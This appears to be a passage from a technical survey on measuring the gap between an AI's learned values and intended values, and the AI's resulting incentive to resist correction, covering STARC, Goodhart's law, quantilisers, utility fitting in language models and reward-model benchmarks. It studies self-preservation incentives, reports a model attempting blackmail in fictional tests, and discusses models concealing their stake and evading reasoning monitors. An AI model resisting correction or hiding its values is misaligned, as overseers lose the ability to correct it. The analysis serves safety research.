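In the example from Gleave and colleagues, humans and the AI both like A best, but humans prefer B to C and the AI prefers C to B. While A is available, the AI loses nothing by being corrected. If A is no longer available, each side's best remaining option is the other's worst.

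Suppose both sides rate A at 1 and their last choice at 0. The table shows what happens when both rate their second choice at 0.99 and when both rate it at 0.01. The distance is the version of STARC that uses the range of returns as its norm, so its maximum is 2.

| Rating of second choice | Distance, A available | AI's stake, A available | Distance, A gone | AI's stake, A gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
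| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0 | 2 | 0.99 (100% of range) |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 2 | 0.01 (100% of range) |

In the second row, the same two sets of values go from almost identical to exact opposites. The loss of A shrinks each side's range from 1 to 0.01, so a disagreement that used to be negligible now accounts for the whole range. But the AI still has only 0.01 at stake in its own units, so even a small disadvantage to resisting could outweigh it.

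The EPIC distance would not change in either row, because it does not depend on which steps are possible as long as the coverage distribution stays the same.

New options can also remove a conflict. If A is gone but a fourth option becomes available that both sides rate highest, the stake falls back to zero.

### Learned in one place, used in another

A small change in how the world works can have the same effect as losing an option. Suppose each time the commuter cycles on a dry day, they win 1,000 if the next day is wet and lose 1,000 if it is dry. The app has learned the owner's table correctly but has swapped the bet's win and loss. When half of all days are wet, both versions of the bet are worth nothing on average, and the owner and the app rank all policies identically.

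If 51% of days are wet, the bet raises the average value of a dry-day ride from 10 to 30 for the owner and lowers it from 10 to −10 for the app. Both still value the bus at 6, so the app takes the bus every day. It would lose 79% of its range if it were corrected.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this result. Suppose someone infers an agent's values from unlimited data on its behaviour in one environment, using any standard model of how values lead to behaviour. For any other environment, even one that differs in a single state, some pairs of reward functions that fit the data are as far apart there as STARC allows. Changing the discount has the same effect, except in environments where actions never influence what happens next. A tiny change is enough because the bets can be as large as we like.

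These are worst cases, and a learning method that favours simple reward functions may never produce enormous bets. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also notes that its version of the result requires rewards that depend on the next state. But the paper offers no guarantee if the new environment contains very different states, because what the AI values there depends mostly on its learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

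Ordinary training can also produce such failures. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward function trained on the true rewards in a small grid world. The learned function closely matched the true rewards there, but an agent following it in a modified world would have earned a true return of zero.

Whether a difference between two reward functions matters depends on where the AI will work. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to bake a cake. If the robot will always work in the same kitchen, it only needs to behave correctly there. In another kitchen it may have new options, and two reward functions that produced the same behaviour in the first kitchen may now produce different behaviour.

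Learning from several environments can help. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies experts who share one reward function but act under different rules. It calls a learned reward function *ε-transferable* if, under every set of rules in a chosen collection, the policy that maximizes it earns a true return within ε of the best possible. This limits the human's loss under those rules, but not what the AI would lose by being corrected.

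### A distance or a sensitivity?

John Wentworth and Alex Turner disagreed about where facts like these belong in the argument about fragile values. Wentworth wanted to account for them when choosing the distance. Researchers could work out once which distances make human values fragile, then ask which distance suits a given scenario. If a single AI rapidly took over, the relevant distance would probably reflect which things that AI considers similar. In an economy run by many AI-managed companies, it might reflect which outcomes are equally profitable.

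Turner argued that fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when something about the starting point changes. We can define it only after specifying how the starting point leads to the outcome and what kind of error we mean. Two people could agree on how far an AI's values are from the intended ones and still disagree about fragility, because one imagines an AI that maximises its values without limit and the other imagines a milder system in a society with good safeguards.

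Wentworth and Turner came close to agreeing on a formulation. Wentworth proposed asking which errors in an AI's values still make its top-ranked outcome, among those its constraints let it reach, nearly the best by the intended values. Turner said this was basically what he had in mind. STARC does part of this by building the rules of the environment into the distance. But it doesn't include how thoroughly the AI searches for the best policy, which Turner's version would have to specify.

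Wentworth illustrated the idea with a toy model of the outcomes near an optimum. For example, let x and y be two ways in which the world can differ from the humans' ideal, and let humans value the result at:

100 − 50x² − 0.5y²

Suppose humans care a hundred times as much about x as about y, with coefficients of 50 and 0.5, and the AI's values have the same shape but peak one unit away. The AI's stake and the human loss are both 0.5 if the peak is shifted along y, and both 50 if it is shifted along x. If the shift is along x but the AI's coefficient for x is 0.5 instead of 50, its stake is only 0.5, while the human loss is still 50.

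Constraints matter as well. If nothing can change x, an error about x is harmless. Suppose the AI's peak is at x = 1, with the original coefficient of 50, but the AI can move x only a limited distance from 0:

| How far the AI can move x | AI's stake | Human loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |

At first, the AI's stake in resisting correction grows much faster than the harm it can do to humans. Humans start at the top of their hill, where the ground is almost flat, so a small move does them little harm. The AI starts partway up its own hill, where every step towards the peak brings a substantial gain. An AI with modest abilities could therefore have a real incentive to resist correction before it can do much harm.

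Wentworth acknowledged that the model has many problems. It is accurate only near the peak, so it can't represent an isolated error far from it, such as the AI's high rating of a crash at the railway junction.

### Searching harder

Greater capability can let an AI reach more outcomes and make it better at finding the ones it rates highest. The AI in the earlier example can bring about any of 1,000 outcomes and overrates only the one humans value least. Suppose it examines some of the outcomes at random and picks the one it rates highest. On average, the result is worth about 0.90 to humans if it examines 10 outcomes and 0.94 if it examines 30. But examining more outcomes also makes it more likely to find the one it overrates, so the average falls to 0.89 with 100 outcomes, 0.50 with 500 and 0 with all 1,000.

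This pattern is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors.
- **Causal:** raising the score doesn't raise the thing that it used to accompany.
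- **Extremal:** the score and the goal come apart in extreme situations.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, or part of the system itself, manipulates the score.

Tests of a weak optimiser may therefore reveal nothing about the later forms.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to explain when further optimisation begins to hurt. They build on the geometry behind STARC, in which each policy is a point, each reward function is a direction, and the angle between two directions measures how far apart the reward functions are. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces.

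Suppose the angle between the learned and intended values is 30°, and training starts from a policy inside the solid. Moving the policy one unit in the learned direction also moves it 0.87 units in the intended direction, so both returns rise. Eventually the path hits a face of the solid and must slide along it. What happens next depends on the angle between the learned direction and a line perpendicular to the face, which is 0° if the path hits the face head-on.

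When the angle at the face is 50°, each unit of sliding raises the learned return by 0.77 and the intended return by at least 0.34. At 20°, it raises the learned return by 0.34, but the intended return may fall by 0.17. In this two-dimensional example, the intended return can fall whenever the angle between the two sets of values is larger than the angle at the face. As training continues, the path meets faces more squarely, so the angle at the face shrinks and a fall becomes more likely.

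Training should therefore stop once each unit of movement raises the learned return by less than sin θ times the length of the learned reward function in this space, where θ is the largest possible angle between the learned and intended values. With an angle of 30° and a length of 1, the threshold is 0.5, so training would continue along the first face and stop at the second. This rule is cautious, because if the intended values differed from the learned ones in the opposite direction, moving along the second face would have raised the intended return by 0.77 per unit.

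Karwowski and colleagues tested this in simulated grids, trees and random environments, using proxies made by mixing the true reward function with a random one. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In further tests, larger angles were correlated with larger falls (0.29), while the number of states made no clear difference.

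The experiments measured only the true return, which corresponds to human value. Every step along the path is an improvement by the AI's own values, even after the true return starts to fall. An AI that cares about R_A would therefore have no reason of its own to stop where humans want it to.

### Limits on optimisation

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit optimisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected value, and picks at random from the top share, q. With q at 10%, no action can be more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. Taylor proved that quantilisers are the best strategies under this kind of limit on expected harm.

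The next table compares a 10% quantiliser that has the AI's values with one that has the intended values. Both sample from the 1,000 outcomes, which are all equally likely in the base distribution.

| AI's error | Stake, maximiser | Human loss, maximiser | Stake, quantiliser | Human loss, quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates the worst outcome | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Underrates the best outcome | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

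The larger loss in each row falls by a factor of about 110, because a quantiliser picks any one outcome at most 1% of the time. But the stake stays small only if the corrected system is also a quantiliser. If a maximiser with the intended values replaces the AI that underrates the best outcome, the maximiser will always choose that outcome, and the AI's stake rises to 0.95.

A quantiliser might accept a correction even when it has a lot to lose, because it doesn't always take the action it rates highest. If one action in a million in the base distribution resists correction, a 10% quantiliser will resist at most once in 100,000 choices on average, however much it stands to lose. Cross and colleagues similarly suggest that quantilisers could be easier to redirect than maximisers, which might try to get around the correction.

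This protection weakens with repetition. Over 100,000 such choices, the chance of resisting at least once could be as high as 63%. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and that much depends on the base distribution. If handing control to a maximiser is a common action in that distribution, a quantiliser may hand over control too. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from.

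Quantilising also reduces performance. In the example above, a 10% quantiliser with exactly the right values achieves 0.95 on average instead of 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects the loss of performance to be too large for this kind of limit to be worthwhile. According to Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

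Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) instead proposes making an AI value additional resources less as it gains more of them. An AI that valued money by its square root, for instance, would prefer a certain $40 (worth 6.3 to it) over a 50% chance of $100 (worth 5). Developers could then pay a misaligned AI not to rebel, because the gains from rebelling would be worth less to it. Unlike a quantiliser, this AI can still maximise expected utility.

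### The options an AI expects to have

An AI deciding whether to resist correction has to consider the options it expects to have later as well as those it has now. In the first example, suppose A is available for ten more steps and then disappears for good, and both sides rate their second choice at 0.99. Testing the AI today would show no disagreement in behaviour and no stake. But if the AI discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, it would lose 90% of its range by being corrected, all of it after the tenth step.

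A test can also overstate the stake. If A is unavailable today but will return for good after ten steps, a test that assumes today's options will last would measure the stake as the AI's whole range, when the AI would lose only 9% of it.

The result also depends on how far ahead the AI plans. If the discount were 0.9 instead of 0.99, the AI about to lose A would have 35% of its range at stake instead of 90%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses training AIs to plan over shorter periods and suggests this need not harm their performance on short tasks. Karwowski and colleagues also found that Goodhart's law had milder effects on short-sighted agents.

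The AI decides based on what it expects, so an AI that wrongly expects to lose A has the same reason to resist as one that is right. An AI that expects to become more capable may also expect resistance to become easier. It would then have a reason to accept a correction it can reverse later but to resist one it can't. Developers can add the new options they foresee to a test environment, but an AI that expects other options may have a stake that the test doesn't measure.

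## Measuring the distance in language models

EPIC and STARC compare two reward functions over the same steps. Researchers can write both functions down for a maze or a simulated robot arm, but nobody has written out what a language model values or everything its developers want from it. Researchers also have no agreed list of outcomes to compare, because people use language models for almost anything they can put into words.

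Researchers can still estimate parts of the distance. They can fit a utility function to a model's choices between outcomes, which gives a rough stand-in for R_A. They can also test *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Those tests measure how closely the training signal matches human judgements, but not what the trained model values.

### Fitting utilities to choices

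Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a single utility function can summarise a language model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and then followed these steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which it would prefer, allowing only a one-letter answer.
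2. Ask ten times, and also swap the order of the outcomes, because some models favour one letter.
3. Record how often the model picks each outcome.
4. Find the utilities that best reproduce these frequencies.
5. Check whether the utilities predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fit.

There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the method concentrates on outcomes that it has rarely compared and whose estimated utilities are close together.

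The fit uses a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome varies at random from one answer to the next, around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts a gap in standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. If the gap is 2, it picks x 98% of the time.

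Across 23 models, the fitted utilities predicted choices better as the models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

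Different models' utilities also became more alike as the models became more capable, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping data. Mazeika and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which equals the Pearson correlation if each set of utilities averages zero. EPIC's formula can convert such correlations into distances. For example, when a language model played American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The corresponding distances are 0.10 and 0.66.

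Two models that have learned the same error can be close to each other and still far from the intended values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers presumably did not intend.

To compare a model with human values, researchers also need a stand-in for R_H. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, in which a language model played six people with profiles from US census data and voted on each pair of outcomes. The votes are therefore one model's predictions of what people would prefer. Llama-3.1-8B's preferences matched the majority vote on 73.2% of test pairs, and on 90.6% after fine-tuning on the assembly's votes.

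### How stable the choices are

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question has no option for it. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and this made the utilities fit much better. That supports their interpretation, although a model that didn't understand a question might behave the same way.

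They also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities remained highly correlated across these variations. However, they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes can hide a large change in the utility of one outcome.

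The apparent purpose of a question can affect a model's answer more than the wording does. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 factual questions with two possible answers each. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The questions tested facts rather than preferences, but the result shows that a forced choice can depend on what a model infers about the person asking.

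Language models' numerical judgements can also be inconsistent. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the cheaper item for the dearer one. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested relationships of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the judgements. The models were estimating another person's preferences, so this doesn't contradict the finding that their own choices are consistent. But a stake is a difference between two utilities, and the models' estimates of such differences were inconsistent.

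### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

The stake matters because it is supposed to give an AI a reason to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities give models such a reason. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, covering policies and the lives of people of different religions or nationalities and animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

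They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a competition. They told the model that if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Three other language models judged the results without being told which outcome the sponsor would fund.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
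|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to try hard or not | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference to how well the models wrote, although they could clearly write better when told to, and wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. If fitted utilities have so little effect on effort, a stake calculated from them may not predict whether a model will resist correction.

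The experiment doesn't rule out motives that could make models resist. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and an assistant trained to do its best on every task has little reason to write a worse essay when the prize is less attractive. A fitted utility function may leave out whatever led Claude models to attempt blackmail in Anthropic's fictional scenarios.

### How benchmarks score reward models

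Developers often train a language model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They first train a reward model on pairs of answers that people or other AI systems have ranked. It usually learns scores r that fit the *Bradley–Terry* formula:

P(answer 1 preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

An answer that scores one point more than another should win 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

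*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. In the first five, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Ties are questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it does better if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than any gap among the right ones. The best reward model in the original results averaged 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

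These benchmark scores predict how well a reward model picks from existing answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between the benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

Training a language model is a harder test of a reward model. Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 of the reward models, using a common algorithm called PPO. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model were built from different base models, and some of the highest-scoring reward models then hardly helped. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary for good training but "not sufficient".

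Other benchmarks have a similar problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), scores on the multilingual M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in results across 17 reward models, while scores on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained over 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with results after PPO, though the two benchmarks it was compared with did worse. Papers that introduce a benchmark usually find that it outperforms others, so their shared finding that accuracy can be a poor guide to results after training is more reliable than any ranking of the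 benchmarks.

A reward model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Some reward models write an explanation before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of their verdicts was only weakly related to the performance of language models trained with them. A score that also checked their explanations had a correlation of 0.947 with performance on one dataset.

### Why accuracy is not enough

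This is partly because accuracy depends only on how many rankings are correct, not on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a language model writes good answers half the time, poor ones half the time and excellent ones almost never. The table shows two possible reward models.

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.01 | 1 |
| Poor | 0 | 0 |

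Reward model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, but it barely distinguishes between the answers the language model usually writes, so training makes slow progress. Reward model 2 gets one pair wrong, but training with it quickly moves the language model from poor answers to good ones. With enough training, only reward model 1 would lead to excellent answers.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow whenever a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a language model is likely to write. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore teach more slowly than an inaccurate one. The best reward model also depends on the language model, because different language models write different answers. They prove some of these results only for a simplified kind of policy, but their experiments with models of up to 8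 billion parameters show the same pattern. Performance after a fixed amount of training therefore reflects how fast a reward model teaches as well as how close it is to the intended values.

High accuracy also doesn't rule out a disastrous error. The AI described earlier, which overrates only the worst of 1,000 outcomes, ranks 999 of the 499,500 pairs wrongly. Its accuracy is therefore 99.8%, but it still picks the worst outcome.

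EPIC or STARC would at least account for the size of the gaps, but no published work appears to apply either to the reward models that train chat assistants. The nearest example is *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses EPIC to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The tasks involved reaching a goal, so the true reward was known. The rewards depended only on the state reached, which reduced the EPIC distance to a simple correlation.

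Comparing two reward models in this way should be easy for single answers to prompts. Researchers could subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers, as Lee and colleagues did for each context, and correlate the two models' results. They would still have to choose which answers to include, because most possible strings of text are gibberish. Comparing a reward model with R_H is harder, since benchmarks record which answers are right but not how much better they are.

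### What choices leave open

Even if a reward model is close to R_H, the stake could still be large, because the trained language model might not value what the reward model rewards. Any estimate of R_A therefore has to come from the language model itself, but choices alone cannot fully determine a reward function. EPIC and STARC are designed to ignore some of this ambiguity, such as scaling and shaping, but the size of the stake can also be ambiguous.

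Mazeika and colleagues note that consistent choices between outcomes that are certain determine utilities only up to transformations that preserve their order. Suppose a model always prefers future F to future H, and H to W. If F has a utility of 1 and W a utility of 0, H's utility could be anywhere in between. Replacing F with H would lower the model's utility by 1% of its range if H is at 0.99, and by 99% if H is at 0.01.

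The Thurstonian model gets around this by inferring the strength of a preference from how consistently the language model chooses. If the language model picks x over y only 60% of the time, it must value them almost equally. This works less well as language models become more decisive, because ten or twenty identical answers can't distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

The estimate also depends on what we assume about errors. Suppose a model picks A over B 75% of the time and A over C 99.9% of the time. The gap between A and C is 4.6 times the gap between A and B if every outcome has the same variance in the Thurstonian model, and 6.3 times with the Bradley–Terry formula.

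Both formulas assume that the chooser usually picks what it values more. An agent that always picked the option it valued less would make the same choices as a rational agent with the opposite values. That extreme seems far-fetched for a language model, but a model could realistically sometimes pick an option it values less because it misread the question or because its training rewarded that answer.

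The formal measures also assume that an AI discounts the future by the same factor, γ, at each step. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 immediately and various sums after delays of up to five years. A hyperbolic curve, in which the discount per month shrinks as the delay grows, fitted its choices much better than a constant γ did.

### One model in many contexts

Using a single distance for a model also assumes that it has the same values in every context. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might then be close to the intended values when answering questions in a chat and far from them when working as an agent with tools. Utilities fitted to one-letter answers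 describe the model in only one, unusual context.

Some training carries over to different contexts. Anthropic found that training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its behaviour in tests that did not resemble that material. To check whether one number can describe a model, researchers can estimate its utilities separately in several contexts and measure how far apart the estimates are.

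### Asking about the stake directly

The stake compares two whole futures, so an estimate based on a list of kayaks and interest rates has to be indirect. A direct estimate would require the model's preferences between three outcomes:

- **F**, the future it favours, optimised for its present values
- **H**, the future after a successful correction, optimised for the intended values
- **W**, a very bad outcome that serves as a common reference point

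Asking whether the model prefers F to H would not show by how much. To find out, testers could offer a choice between H for certain and a gamble that gives F with probability q and W otherwise. They would vary q until the model chose each option equally often. If that happens at q*, and the model values a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, then:

U(H) = q* × U(F) + (1 − q*) × U(W)

[U(F) − U(H)] / [U(F) − U(W)] = 1 − q*

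The left-hand side of the second line is the stake as a share of the gap between F and W. For instance, the AI at the railway junction rates a crash at 1.0, a clear run at 0.9 and its worst outcome at 0.4. It would be indifferent at a probability of 83%, which gives a stake of 17%. If it rated the crash at 0.91, it would be indifferent at 98%, which gives a stake of 2%.

The choice of W affects the answer. If W is far worse than anything that could happen, even a large loss will look like a small share. A useful W would be the outcome of a failed attempt to resist. q* is then the chance of success above which the model would rather resist than accept correction. To measure the human loss, testers could likewise ask people whether they would take F for certain or a gamble between H and W. This requires a W that people consider at least as bad as F.

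Small stakes would be hard to measure. To tell a stake of 1% from one of 0.1%, testers would have to find out whether a model switches at a probability of 99% or 99.9%. Larger models value gambles more consistently, but their remaining errors could easily exceed that difference. Testers could check a model's consistency with an intermediate outcome, M. If the model values M at 0.5 and H at 0.95, on a scale from W at 0 to F at 1, it should be indifferent between H and a gamble with a 90% chance of F and a 10% chance of M. If its answers are inconsistent, 1 − q* doesn't measure anything stable.

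An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues comes close to part of this design. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and, for each pair, described a future in which the model's preference had reversed. They then fitted utilities to both these descriptions and the original outcomes. The larger the model, the more it tended to disfavor reversals of its strong preferences. They stress that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

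The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show how much a model would give up to avoid a reversal. It also doesn't separate a dislike of having different values from a dislike of what those values would cause. Testers could separate the two by adding a version of H in which the model keeps its values but another system, with the intended values, controls the future.

### When the answers would be untrustworthy

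Describing F and H is itself difficult. Testers can't describe in detail the future a model favours unless they already know its values. They could write "a future optimised for your present values" and let the model fill in the details, but it may be unable to predict what future its values would produce. If the description omits a detail that matters, such as the resources needed to paint paperclips blue, the model's answer could be sincere but wrong.

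The stake a model reports might not be sincere. An AI with a lot to lose by being corrected has a reason to hide this, because admitting it would invite correction. Developers also train models to say that they accept human oversight, so a model might choose H at any odds out of habit. In both cases, the stake would appear to be zero. Good answers can depend heavily on what a model thinks its testers want. The late version of o3, for example, kept its promises only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A report of a large stake is less likely to be strategic, but it could come from a model imitating the rebellious AIs of science fiction.

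Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to determine how far its values are from the intended ones. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability researchers are therefore prioritizing methods that examine a model's internal activations.

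Such methods can sometimes reveal why a model gave a particular answer. Goel and colleagues traced many of Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers to a single internal feature associated with refusal, and suppressing it restored accuracy to 93%. Preferences are harder to check because there is no answer key. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its activations, but they trained the predictor on the model's stated choices. If those choices were insincere, the predictor would have learned to reproduce them.
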